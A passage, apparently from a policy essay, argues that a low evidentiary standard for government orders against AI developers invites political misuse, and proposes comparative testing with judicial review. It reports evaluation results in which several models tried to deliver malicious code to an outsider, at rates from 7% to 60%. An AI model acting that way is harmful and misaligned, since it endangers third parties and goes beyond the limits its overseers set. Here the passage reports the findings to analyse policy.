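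Such a low standard is open to political misuse. In AISI's exercises, six of the eight models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider, so a government that wanted to punish a particular developer could probably find adequate evidence against it. If the government did not publish that evidence, as happened when Commerce acted against Anthropic, outsiders could not easily judge its motive.

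Officials could answer much of this objection by running the same test on rival models and publishing the results with the order. On AISI's figures, they could explain why they had singled out Mythos 5, at 60%, but would find it hard to explain an order against GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7%, if they left GPT-6 Astra in use at 32%. An independent judge could check the comparison within two weeks. That check would not catch an official who chose the test because a disfavoured company was likely to fail it, so the law should let the company propose a second test and require the judge to consider both results.
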